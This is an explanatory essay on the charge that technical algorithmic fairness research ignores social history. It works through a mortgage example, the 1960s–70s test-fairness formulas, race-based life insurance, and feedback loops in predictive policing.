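# Sociopolitical amnesia in technical research on algorithmic fairness

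## What does it mean to say that fairness research forgets history?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research, mostly in computer science, on whether automated decisions treat social groups fairly. Since about 2011, its researchers have written mathematical definitions of fairness and built methods to measure or enforce them in areas such as lending, hiring and criminal justice. "Sociopolitical amnesia" is a label for an objection to this technical research. Critical scholars from the social sciences, the humanities, law and computing itself argue that it treats bias as a defect in data or models, and so overlooks the laws, institutions and practices that produced the disparities between groups.

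### A mortgage model and five measures of fairness

Suppose a bank uses a prediction model to decide who gets a mortgage. The model is a formula that a computer fits to the records of past borrowers. It turns facts about an applicant, such as income and debts, into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves everyone whose score passes a cut-off. The target, the outcome the bank wants to predict, is whether the applicant will repay. Race and sex are protected attributes, which means that discrimination law restricts decisions based on them. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, religion, national origin and age are also protected in US lending, housing, employment and education, but US law has no such rule about caste. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the recorded outcome occurs, here the share who repay.

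The counts below are invented. They also assume something no real bank knows, namely whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 5 |
| Would default, approved | 4 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 16 | 40 |
| Total applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Base rate | 80% | 50% |

Write G for the group, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, D = 1 if the bank approves, and S for the score. A fairness measure compares some statistic across the groups:

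- Demographic parity: P(D=1 | G) is the same in both groups. The bank approves equal shares of each. Here it approves 76% of Group 1 and 55% of Group 2, so parity fails.
- Equal true positive rates: P(D=1 | Y=1, G) is the same. Among people who would repay, equal shares get the loan. The bank approves 72 of 80 and 45 of 50, which is 90% both times.
- Equal false positive rates: P(D=1 | Y=0, G) is the same. Among people who would default, equal shares get the loan. The figures are 4 of 20 and 10 of 50, so 20% both times. (Researchers call this and the previous condition together "equalised odds".)
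- Predictive parity: P(Y=1 | D=1, G) is the same. Among approved applicants, equal shares repay. In Group 1 it is 72 of 76, about 95%; in Group 2 it is 45 of 55, about 82%.
- Calibration: P(Y=1 | S=s, G) = s for every score s. A score of 0.7 means that 70 in 100 such applicants repay, whichever group they belong to. Checking this takes the scores themselves, which the table leaves out.

So the same 200 decisions pass two of these tests and fail two others. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) tabulates twenty measures of this kind, most of them defined for one protected attribute with two values. Passing a test can also mean little, since a lender could reach demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other (University of Toronto slides).

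None of the five formulas has a term for why the base rates are 80% and 50%. The difference could go back to redlining, the US practice of marking districts as bad credit risks because of who lived there. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, note that redlining steered Black households into particular neighbourhoods, and that race and postcode remain strongly correlated as a result. Families whom lenders shut out of home ownership would have less wealth to draw on in a bad year, so Group 2's 50% would be partly a result of earlier lenders' decisions. Every percentage in the list would be the same whether or not those decisions contributed to the difference.

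### The main statements of the argument

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, objected that the field was seeking a kind of fairness detached from the social and historical setting of the decision. In 2019, Selbst, boyd and colleagues named five "traps" that designers can fall into when they abstract a system from its social context, and Hoffmann published a critique that starts from discrimination law. In 2020, Hanna and co-authors criticized the treatment of race as a natural, fixed attribute, and Ochigame traced statistical fairness back to old disputes over insurance. Some of these critics did technical work themselves. Green and Hu both worked at Harvard's school of engineering, and two of Selbst's co-authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had already co-written a technical paper in 2015 on disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral rule can be unlawful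 because of its unequal and unjustified effects.

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) sorts the criticisms in 58 sources from 2015 to 2021 into nine themes. Four concern what the mathematics leaves out: how researchers define fairness, how they turn a social problem into a prediction problem, what they lose through abstraction, and how they classify people by race. Two more concern data collection and long-term effects. The last three concern power, and cover companies' use of fairness work to fend off regulation, the exclusion of affected people from design, and "predatory inclusion", which draws those people into systems that harm them, as when developers add marginalised people's faces to a recognition system and so extend surveillance over them. History matters a good deal to the first four themes and less to the last three, since a company could know the history of redlining and still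 lobby against regulation. Weinberg included only works explicitly framed as critiques, so the survey describes the critics' views and cannot measure how common the faults are.

### Hoffmann: bad actors, bad data

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that work on fair algorithms has inherited the weaknesses of US antidiscrimination law, starting with its focus on blame. In 1978, the legal scholar Alan Freeman argued that the Supreme Court had reduced discrimination to the misconduct of identifiable wrongdoers. A plaintiff had to identify a party at fault and link its actions to a particular injury. The case did not address other conditions that held the plaintiff back, even when winning would change nothing unless those conditions also changed.

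Hoffmann sees the same search for a culprit in computing. Some people blame programmers' blind spots. Others drop the idea of bad intent and say that bias "sneaks in" through the training data, but they still look for a single faulty part, blaming "bad data" or "bad algorithms" instead of a bad actor. In the mortgage case, an auditor who took this approach would ask which variable lowers Group 2's scores, then remove or reweight it. The auditor would not consider how Group 2 came to have less wealth, because that history is not a fault in any component.

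The vocabulary of fairness research may encourage this forgetting. Kinjal Dave, in an essay for the research institute Data & Society, traces "bias" to social psychology and to work on stereotypes that began with Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922). In that tradition, the word describes how an individual perceives other people. Calling an algorithm biased then treats it as a flawed individual, although it is used within institutions such as schools, businesses and governments. Dave would rather borrow from Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton, who coined "institutional racism" in 1967.

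Hoffmann next draws on Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the concept of intersectionality. When Black women brought employment cases, courts compared them with Black men on race and with white women on sex. Each comparison group had an advantage that the plaintiffs lacked, which is partly why the claims failed. Computer scientists had noticed a similar problem by 2017, when Kearns and co-authors proposed checking fairness across exponentially many combinations of attributes. Hoffmann calls this an improvement but says it is not what Crenshaw meant, because multiplying the categories does not explain how institutions create and rank them.

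The central part of the argument is about advantage. Courts and fairness measures both focus on who is worse off, and both treat the better-off group as the norm. In the table, the bank wrongly refuses one in ten creditworthy applicants from each group. But someone with money and free time can contest a wrong refusal, and someone without them often cannot, so equal error rates can lead to unequal harm. The error rates also don't show how one group came to have the money. Hoffmann adds that rights, opportunities and resources are too short a list of the goods at stake. The degrading search results for "black girls" that Safiya Noble documented injure people's dignity without depriving them of a loan or a job.

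Hoffmann acknowledges that this argument relies on analogy and chosen examples and concerns only the United States, and adds that the diagnosis is not fatal. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because a court must decide whether somebody is liable, whereas an engineer need not. Looking for the faulty part can also be useful, since a bank can drop a bad variable this week even though it cannot undo decades of housing policy. Barocas and Selbst, whom Hoffmann cites, defended data mining in 2016 as one strategy among several against discrimination. Mitchell and co-authors, in Weinberg's summary, likewise allow that fairness measures can show where an intervention is necessary. These replies do not rebut Hoffmann's observation that researchers "admit, but place beyond the scope of analysis" the structural causes.

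### Why "amnesia"

Admitting a fact and then setting it aside differs from ordinary forgetting. The philosopher Charles Mills offers a better model in "White Ignorance," a 2007 chapter in a volume edited by Sullivan and Tuana. He describes how members of a group can fail to know their own history without any of them losing a memory.

Societies choose what to remember and record those choices in textbooks, holidays and monuments. One group may want to suppress what another wants to commemorate, so collective memory comes with what Mills calls collective amnesia. One example is the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where, by Adam Hochschild's account, ten million people died. Officials in Brussels burned the state archives for eight days. In the 1970s a Belgian ambassador in West Africa came across a passing reference to the deaths in a Liberian newspaper and took it for slander, because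 nobody had passed the knowledge on.

Mills then shows how such a gap affects reasoning about the present. When people forget Jim Crow, the laws and customs that segregated the American South, Black and white Americans seem always to have had equal opportunities. It then seems natural to take the same poverty figures as proof that Black Americans are unwilling to work. Similarly, someone who knows nothing of redlining might read the 50% base rate in the mortgage table as a fact about the character of Group 2.

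Mills adds that forgetting is not necessary when nobody collected the testimony. Datasets show both patterns: some information is discarded, and some is never collected. Tang and colleagues point out that the Communities and Crime dataset originally included geographic information, which researchers dropped during processing. The Adult dataset, a standard test bed for fairness methods, has no addresses.

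The comparison has limits. Mills is writing about ignorance that white supremacy produces, and McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, objects that the concept treats white consciousness as a monolith. Applied to computer scientists, the concept need not imply a racial motive. Some critics think their training is enough to explain the ignorance. Malazita and Resetar, whom Weinberg cites, describe a discipline that teaches technical skill apart from social and political questions. But Mills's insistence on truth and falsity applies well to fairness research. He holds that ignorance makes sense only by contrast with possible knowledge. On this view, a charge of amnesia is a factual claim that evidence can count against.

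### Three claims and how to test them

The charge that fairness research forgets history combines three separate claims: that technical fairness research leaves out social history, that this omission leads to wrong diagnoses and remedies, and that the field is repeating earlier episodes.

Testing whether fairness research omits history would require reading a representative sample of papers and datasets and noting whether history appears in them and whether it affects the method. Complaints from critics cannot settle the question. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a comparison of software engineering with the human sciences, found 20 articles that fault fairness work for missing the complexity of social life, but this shows only that critics agree with each other. Tang and colleagues offer better evidence, since several of them build fairness methods themselves. They list causal models of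 discrimination that include no address-related variable, and they note that Folktables, a software package that prepares US census data for fairness research, drops addresses from all but one of its prediction tasks. Bian and You report hearing, in conversation and in peer review, that societal considerations are not a computer scientist's job, but this evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from outside the fairness community.

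The claim that fairness research leaves out history can mean that the research doesn't mention history, or that history doesn't shape its choice of data, target or measure. In the opening pages of the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) gives historical redlining as a reason why a credit model may refuse creditworthy minority applicants. The thesis then turns to better statistical tests, and to networks and rankings. It is a counterexample on the first reading but looks more like an instance on the second, although Ferrara does treat the shape of networks as partly a product of historical constraints. The second reading is the one worth testing, because it matches Hoffmann's remark about scope.

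Leaving out history does not automatically lead to the wrong remedy. A bank that discovers mistyped incomes can correct them without knowing the history of housing policy. If a system passed its fairness test, or received its technical fix, and kept hurting people in a way that someone who knew the history would have expected, that would be evidence that the omission does harm. Ordinary audits that found the fault and fixed it would be evidence against this.

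Tang and colleagues give two examples of disparities among women of the same race. Among African American women in California, median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one US healthcare system with a uniform guideline, White women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in rich areas. An audit by race and sex would put each group of women in a single category and miss these differences. The examples show what such an audit can miss, but not that any deployed model caused harm as a result.

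In their mathematical model of college admissions, a racial quota can set a higher bar for non-minority applicants from a poor region than for minority applicants from a rich one, and this becomes more likely as the two regions grow more equal. The result rests on the assumption that academic preparation depends on region alone, with no discrimination inside schools. Here, considering where applicants come from weakens the case for a race-based remedy, which many critical scholars might not expect.

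One technical reply is to treat neighbourhood conditions as another attribute and apply the existing tools. Tang and colleagues consider this reply and answer that policy can alter these conditions. A government can improve the school funding or air quality in a postcode, but a method that only equalises predictions across areas will not identify which of these to change. If the technical reply is right, however, the omission is easy to repair, and much of the second claim amounts to saying that datasets lack some variables.

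Whether fairness research repeats the past is a question for the historical record. Repetition is not one of Weinberg's nine themes, but it comes up in the survey's introduction, which describes earlier arguments over insurance pricing and over the fairness of tests in schools and workplaces. Similar formulas would be weak evidence of repetition, because two generations can arrive at the same equation independently when the mathematics leaves few choices. Supporting the claim requires showing that earlier researchers tried to settle a political dispute by defining fairness, that a failure can be traced to that attempt, and that later researchers went ahead without knowing about the failure or without taking it into account.

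## What happened to earlier attempts to define fairness by formula?

In the earlier disputes over tests and insurance, specialists offered statistical definitions of fairness while people outside their professions were asking for something else. But each dispute involved different specialists, who stood to gain different things.

### Test fairness after the Civil Rights Act

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in universities that take federal money and in firms with fifteen or more employees. Both relied on tests to choose applicants, so the tests came under suspicion. In 1964, an examiner for the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for unequal backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the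 test and declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

Psychologists who studied testing tried to define fairness with statistics. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace their work and match it to modern fairness measures. The match is close because a test resembles a prediction model. The test questions correspond to the model's inputs, the test score to the model's score, and the later result that the test should predict, such as college grades or job performance, to the model's target.

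T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed the first quantitative measure of test bias in 1966. She defined a test as biased if one group's actual college grades fell consistently above or below the line that best predicted grades from test scores for all students together. Cleary tried this on SAT scores and grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. She identified Black students from an admissions office's data, an NAACP list and class photographs. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn, which by Cleary's definition is a bias in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may instead be biased against Black students, but less so than the grades. Cleary's method cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that the grades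 are unbiased.

Robert Guion, who wrote about hiring in the same year, thought that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence." He held that an employer discriminates unfairly when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. This is a special case of what computer scientists have called individual fairness since 2012. Guion also saw that this definition is difficult to apply, because nobody can observe a probability of success before hiring, only who succeeded afterward. In 1971, Einhorn and Bass turned the idea into a procedure in which the employer picks a minimum chance of success, say 70%, and applies it to every group.

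Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that a common prediction line was the wrong requirement. When base rates differ, a test that satisfies Cleary's rule can still produce different rates of wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. Thorndike wanted each group's acceptance rate to be proportional to the share of its members who would succeed. Cole's *Bias in Selection* explains the rule with two groups whose success rates are 50% and 80%, the same as the base rates in the mortgage table. Their selection rates should then be in the ratio 50 to 80. The invented bank approves 55% and 76%, so it breaks Thorndike's rule in Group 2's favour.

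Nancy Cole wrote that report for the American College Testing Program, and it appeared as a journal article in 1973. It compares the rules by whose interests each one serves. Under Cleary's rule, a college gets the students with the highest predicted grades. But if the test predicts poorly for one group, the cut-off for that group goes up, so a weakness in the test puts its members at a disadvantage. Einhorn and Bass's procedure has the same effect. Cole called it the "employer's model" because it lets the employer set the level of risk. Cole's own proposal starts from the applicant's interests and requires equal true positive rates, which were described in the mortgage example. In 2016 Hardt and co-authors introduced the same condition to machine learning as "equality of opportunity".

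In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, added rules that also cover the people an institution turns away. Here are the rules that depend only on counts of decisions and outcomes, applied to the mortgage table.

| Proposal | What must be equal across groups | Modern name | The bank's result (Group 1, Group 2) |
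|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971 | Acceptances per person who would succeed | None in common use | 0.95, 1.10: fails |
| Cole, 1973 | Share accepted among those who would succeed | Equality of opportunity | 90%, 90%: passes |
| Linn, 1973 | Share who succeed among those accepted | Predictive parity | 95%, 82%: fails |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Cole's share, plus the share refused among those who would fail | Equalised odds | 90%, 90% and 80%, 80%: passes |
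| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Linn's share, plus the share who would fail among those refused | Conditional use accuracy equality | 95%, 82% and 67%, 89%: fails |

Among the researchers in the table, Robert Linn and the pair Petersen and Novick set out their conditions to map the possibilities rather than to recommend a rule.

### Darlington's four answers

Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 why the rules would not converge. He put them into one notation, in which A is the applicant's group, R the test score and Y the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between two of these. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two of the correlations are taken as given: ρ(AY), the gap between the groups in the outcome, and ρ(RY), how well the test predicts. The question is how strongly a fair score may correlate with group, ρ(AR). Darlington listed four answers:

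- ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) / ρ(RY). This is Cleary's rule. Once the score is known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.
- ρ(AR) = ρ(AY). This is Thorndike's rule. The score is as closely tied to group as the outcome is.
- ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) × ρ(RY). Once the outcome is known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction of the score. Cole noted that the equal opportunity model satisfies this one.
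- ρ(AR) = 0. The score has no correlation with group at all.

Suppose group and outcome correlate at 0.2, and score and outcome at 0.5. The permitted correlation between group and score is then 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 under Cleary's rule, 0.2 under Thorndike's, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 under the rule that Cole's model satisfies, and 0 under the last. A test whose actual correlation is 0.2 is therefore fair under Thorndike's rule, biased against the group with the better outcomes under Cleary's, and biased against the group with the worse outcomes under Cole's.

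The size of the disagreement depends on how good the test is:

| Correlation of score with outcome | Cleary | Thorndike | Cole | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

For a test as poor as the one in the top row, Cleary's rule allows a perfect correlation between score and group, so a "test" that recorded only the applicant's race would pass. If the test is any worse, no score can satisfy the rule. Cleary's, Thorndike's and Cole's rules agree only when the test predicts perfectly or when the groups do not differ in the outcome. Computer scientists proved similar impossibility results for modern fairness measures from 2016 onwards.

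If the three variables are normally distributed, Cleary's rule is what computer scientists call sufficiency (a condition that any calibrated score meets), the rule that Cole's model satisfies amounts to equalised odds, and zero correlation amounts to demographic parity. Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no modern counterpart to Thorndike's rule. The correlation it requires is the geometric mean of those required by Cleary's and Cole's rules (the square root of 0.4 × 0.1 is 0.2), and they write all three rules as one formula, ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) × ρ(RY)^λ, with λ equal to −1, 0 or 1. Setting λ at 0.5 would give 0.14, a compromise between Thorndike and Cole of the kind that Darlington had warned "may end up satisfying nobody".

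Darlington advised giving up the search for a culturally fair test and deciding openly how much a college values admitting members of a particular group. If a college considers a minority applicant with a predicted grade average of 2.7 as desirable as a majority applicant with 3.0, the difference, which Darlington called k, is 0.3. The college then subtracts k from each majority applicant's predicted average and selects on the resulting figures. When k is zero, this is the same as Cleary's rule. The college has to choose k itself and defend the choice if challenged, because no statistic can determine it.

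### A moratorium, and the end of the formulas

In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists published a petition calling for a moratorium on standardised tests, which it said served to "maintain and justify" the systematic denial of economic opportunity. None of the rules above could have answered that demand, because they covered only how an institution that went on testing should build the test or use the scores. In 1974 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, also demanded a moratorium, but only on tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias, and statisticians could work on that correction. Defenders of testing replied that the alternatives, such as interviews, would let in more subjective bias.

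After the 1976 special issue, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately. By then several of the people who had written the definitions were saying that no definition could settle the matter. "Values are implicit in the models," Linn wrote that year, and they needed explicit treatment. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt linked the competing rules to rival ethical positions, including individualism and proportional representation. Petersen and Novick concluded that group parity was unworkable and could sanction the discrimination it was meant to correct. They thought the real problem was to find "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". Work on formulas had led the psychologists to a question about what society owed to whom, and Novick and Petersen proposed to select people by maximising expected utility,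 with a high value on equalising opportunity.

In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky looked back on the episode. They found that the research had produced no generally agreed method for telling whether a test is fair, and "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness". They also found that the profession and the public were often at odds. The public worried most about the misuse of test results, which the profession had not acted strongly against.

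In 1979, following these attempts, Janice Scheuneman introduced a method for finding bias in single questions. Test designers still use it, under the name differential item functioning. It checks whether people of equal ability from different groups are equally likely to get a question right. The measure of ability is usually the total score on the same test, which the test producer controls, so the producer no longer needs an outside measure of success. This makes the method practical but limits what it can detect. It can identify a question that disadvantages one group more than the rest of the test does, but it misses a disadvantage spread evenly across the whole test because no question stands out from the others.

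US federal guidelines on hiring tests also adopted a statistical standard. *Junk science test validity and the uniform guidelines for personnel selection procedures* (2013) explains that the guidelines treat a test as unfair when one ethnic group scores higher and no matching difference appears in a measure of job performance. The article warns that studies of test fairness can be manipulated unless someone prescribes proper statistical procedures and defines what counts as job performance.

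One formula went into large-scale use in 1981, when the US Employment Service, without public debate, began ranking each test-taker as a percentile within their own ethnic group. Percentiles within a group have the same spread in every group, so the adjusted scores met Darlington's condition of no correlation. The method worked statistically as designed, but by the middle of the decade "race-norming" was a heated political controversy, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

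The testing profession now takes a broader view of fairness. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the field, treats fairness as a concern at every stage, from designing a test to using its results. It also uses the term "racialized status" instead of "race", on the grounds that society assigns people to racial groups and subjects them to racism.

### Insurance and the idea of actuarial fairness

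Life insurers had faced the same question about eighty years earlier. In the 1870s Prudential and Metropolitan Life began selling small policies that paid for a worker's last illness and burial. Agents collected the premiums door to door, in multiples of five or ten cents a week. At first Black and white customers got the same terms. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) reports that in March 1881 Prudential's secretary, John F. Dryden, told agents that new policies for Black adults would pay a third less for the same premium, because of "excessive mortality". Metropolitan adopted the same reduction later that year.

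Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature who was born in South Carolina before the Civil War, introduced a bill in 1884 to forbid the practice. According to *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020), the bill's opponents cited death statistics. Chappelle and his allies mainly disputed the relevance of those numbers. They spoke of the future and of Black Americans' potential to achieve equality, which figures on past deaths could not measure. The bill passed. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey followed with similar laws, and the Massachusetts ban remains in the state's statutes as *Section 122* (Massachusetts General Court).

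The laws against unequal rates did not get Black people insured, because they could not make companies seek Black customers. Metropolitan told its agents to stop soliciting them in the states concerned, and Prudential stopped everywhere. In 1896 Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman (not the Hoffmann who wrote the 2019 critique), published a study showing that Black death rates were nearly twice white ones at most ages. He attributed the difference to innate racial traits, yet he later connected cancer and tuberculosis in the general population with social and economic conditions. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, add that Hoffman used the figures to argue that equal rates would be statistically inequitable, so that not insuring Black people was the only way to obey the law.

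This is a clear case of sociopolitical amnesia, because the death rates were real but Hoffman left out what had produced them. The insurers' appeal to accuracy was also selective. Among Metropolitan's policyholders between 1911 and 1916, Black men aged 35 to 44 died at a rate 20% above that of white men, and white men of that age died at a rate more than 72% above that of white women. Metropolitan had charged by race since 1907, when its historian said that equal premiums "would have been discrimination against the whites", but it did not charge by sex. Heen concludes that the companies treated white men as the norm, which is also Hoffmann's complaint about fairness measures.

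Insurers stopped setting rates by race while the racial gap in mortality remained. Metropolitan equalised rates on some of its new policies in 1948, and by the early 1960s the industry had adopted mortality tables that merged the races. Heen credits pressure from civil rights groups and the discrediting of biological ideas about race after the Second World War. Death rates were also falling for everyone, so companies could equalise prices while cutting them for all customers. Statutes seem to have mattered less. As late as 2005, a court held that no law barred a life insurer from using race in underwriting (McGlamery 2009, *Race Based Underwriting and the Death of Burial Insurance*). *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance*, a statistical study, finds no difference between states with strong and weak anti-discrimination laws in how likely Black people are to buy coverage relative to white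 people, but it covers the modern market and is only weak evidence about the 1880s.

In the 1970s, civil rights activists fought insurers over redlining, and feminists fought them over prices based on sex. The industry responded with "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. It promoted the idea through advertising and presented risk classification as too technical for activists to understand. According to Ochigame, insurers had used this strategy by the early 1980s to defeat the campaign for a federal law requiring the same rates for women and men.

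Drawing on the historian Caley Horan, Ito argues in *Supposedly 'fair' algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* that the activists lost because of the arguments they chose. They disputed whether particular statistics were accurate or particular categories valid, when they should have asked whether insurance ought to work on actuarial fairness at all. In lawsuits over car insurance, for example, plaintiffs argued that women's claims cost less because women drove fewer miles, so mileage was the true cause and sex a poor proxy. The plaintiffs thereby accepted that people should pay according to risk and disputed only how to measure it.

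Ito's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the outcome depends on what an industry can do after it loses as well as on what its opponents say. Chappelle refused to argue on the insurers' terms and won, but the insurers abandoned Black customers anyway. A 2011 European court decision supports Ito better. It banned the use of sex in setting insurance prices on the ground that people have no influence over their sex, a moral reason that holds however well sex predicts claims. Heen (2014), in *Nondiscrimination in Insurance*, likewise argues that insurance categories raise distributional and political issues that actuarial technique alone cannot resolve.

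### Credit scores and parole

Lenders and prison authorities took up similar methods. Until the 1960s, US credit bureaus relied largely on reports of a person's "character" drawn from interviews. Statistical scores then replaced these reports, and there was some reason to hope that they would reduce prejudice. In the 1970s, lawmakers considered an extension of anti-discrimination law that would have banned the scorecards sold by Fair, Isaac & Company. The company appealed to the objectivity of statistics, escaped the ban, and helped establish statistical scoring as the proper way for a lender to show compliance with the law's definition of fairness.

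In the 1920s and 1930s, sociologists of the Chicago School proposed using regression, which fits a prediction formula to past cases, to decide who should get parole in Illinois. The practice spread across the country only in the 1980s, under a policy of "selective incapacitation", which used predictions to decide whom to keep locked up. The prison population grew dramatically in the same period. Ochigame rightly calls the relationship between the two complex, because the timing alone doesn't prove that prediction caused the growth.

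### How close is the parallel?

Ochigame points to a large difference between the insurers, who equated fairness with accurate prediction, and today's fairness researchers. Because most researchers now accept that an accurate model can be unfair, they treat accuracy and fairness as separate goals that often compete. In the mortgage example, an insurer of the 1970s would have been satisfied once Group 2's scores matched its repayment record. A researcher today can also ask for equal true positive rates and accept some loss of profit to get them. So it would be unfair to equate modern fairness measures with actuarial fairness. Ochigame still objects that neither approach addresses whether anyone should use the system at all.

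The test researchers are a much closer match, although Ochigame's history leaves them out. They too separated fairness from accuracy, and they wrote several of the same equations. Critical scholars could take their failure to agree as proof that formulas cannot settle fairness, and that seems right to a point, but it does not follow that the work failed because it was technical. Congress and the courts, which were not technical bodies, also gave no clear answer in those years on how to balance social justice against the law's traditional concern with the individual. Race-norming met its statistical goal and ended because voters and politicians disagreed about whether the goal was just. In both cases people disagreed about values, and they would have done so without the mathematics.

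Calculation has sometimes settled a political dispute. When England and Scotland negotiated their union in 1706, the English government was to compensate Scottish stakeholders for higher future taxes. A compound-interest calculation put the compensation at £398,085 and 10 shillings, and the English agreed to pay it. But the two sides were arguing about the size of a payment, while Americans in the 1970s had not agreed that anything was owed.

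The technical approach was partly to blame. Hutchinson and Mitchell think interest died out as researchers moved away from the practical needs of society, politics and the law and towards trying to identify fairness unambiguously. Cole and Zieky's remark about misuse supports this view. Much of the research was about how to choose cut-offs, while the public was complaining about how institutions used the scores.

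Not everyone in testing had forgotten the history. In 1961, before any of these formulas existed, Anne Anastasi wrote that no test score can reveal the origin of the behaviour it reflects, and that comparing groups could directly answer only the question "How do these groups differ under existing cultural conditions?" Critical scholars make much the same point about algorithms today. Anastasi was an expert on tests, so technical training need not produce amnesia.

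The episode also left useful results. Because of Darlington's proof, later researchers need not search for a rule that satisfies everyone, and with k an institution can state its values as a number that others can dispute. Thorndike pointed out that fairness depends on how a score is used, not on the score alone, and Hutchinson and Mitchell find this point largely implicit or missing in machine learning. They also recommend borrowing from differential item functioning. For example, a bank could compare incomes across groups among applicants with the same predicted chance of repaying. If Group 2's applicants needed higher incomes to get the same score, the bank would have a reason to look for the cause, which might well lie in the history of housing.

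The charge of repetition also depends on what later researchers knew of this failure. Hutchinson and Mitchell say that some of the older insights have "largely gone overlooked", and the independent reappearance of Cole's rule after 43 years would fit that. They do not establish which modern authors had read the testing literature. But they were fairness researchers at Google and presented their history at the field's conference in January 2019, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for work published since then.

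## How does past discrimination get into the data?

T. Anne Cleary's check on the SAT took college grades as the truth about students. A prediction model treats its training records the same way, although many of them come from institutions that treated groups unequally. A police database, for instance, leaves out most of the offences that people commit. It contains those that an officer saw or a resident reported, and that somebody then wrote down. Roughly:

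recorded offences = offences committed × share that police learn of and record

The share of crimes that police record depends on where officers patrol, whom they stop and which residents are willing to call them. If that share differs between two districts, their records will differ even when people in both behave alike.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Suppose North and South each have 1,000 drug offences a year. The city has 30 patrols, and for reasons that go back decades, 20 of them work in North and 10 in South. Each patrol records ten offences a year, so North has 200 on file and South has 100. The other 800 in North and 900 in South go unrecorded. If the police chief assigns next year's patrols in proportion to the files, 20 go to North again and 10 to South, and the following year's files again show 200 and 100. The ratio stays at two to one for as long as the rule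 lasts, and each year's figures appear to justify the allocation.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this situation with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball for each offence on file in North and one black ball for each in South. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find an offence, they add another ball of the same colour.

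When the two districts have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution determined only by the starting number of balls of each colour. With 200 red balls and 100 of the other colour at the start, the share averages two-thirds and falls between about 61% and 72% in 19 cases out of 20. With 2 and 1, it still averages two-thirds but varies much more, and North ends up with less than half in one case out of four. The police do not learn in either case that the districts have equal crime.

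A small real difference in crime changes the result. If a patrol finds crime on 10% of its visits to North and 11% of its visits to South, Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to South. In the example with 30 patrols, each round of proportional assignment multiplies the ratio of South's patrols to North's by 11/10. South starts with half as many as North, overtakes it after eight rounds, and after fifty has about 59 patrols for every one in North. A split in proportion to crime would be 11 to 10. North's earlier excess of patrols does not affect the final result. In this model, past policing can determine the outcome when districts have the same crime rate, and feedback can also turn a small difference in crime into a large new disparity in patrols.

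### Oakland's drug records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already tried the idea on real records from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they applied rates from the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents who match the census. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city. But the areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere.

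They then fed the police records into an algorithm that PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, had published. It borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a grid square r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_r is the square's background rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times t_i. Each crime raises the prediction by an amount that θ and ω determine, and the effect then fades at the speed ω. The formula contains nothing about race. Even so, when Lum and Isaac ran it for every day of 2011, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey implied roughly equal drug use. In a second simulation they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Once those extra crimes entered the data, the predictions for the targeted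 squares climbed further and further above the rest.

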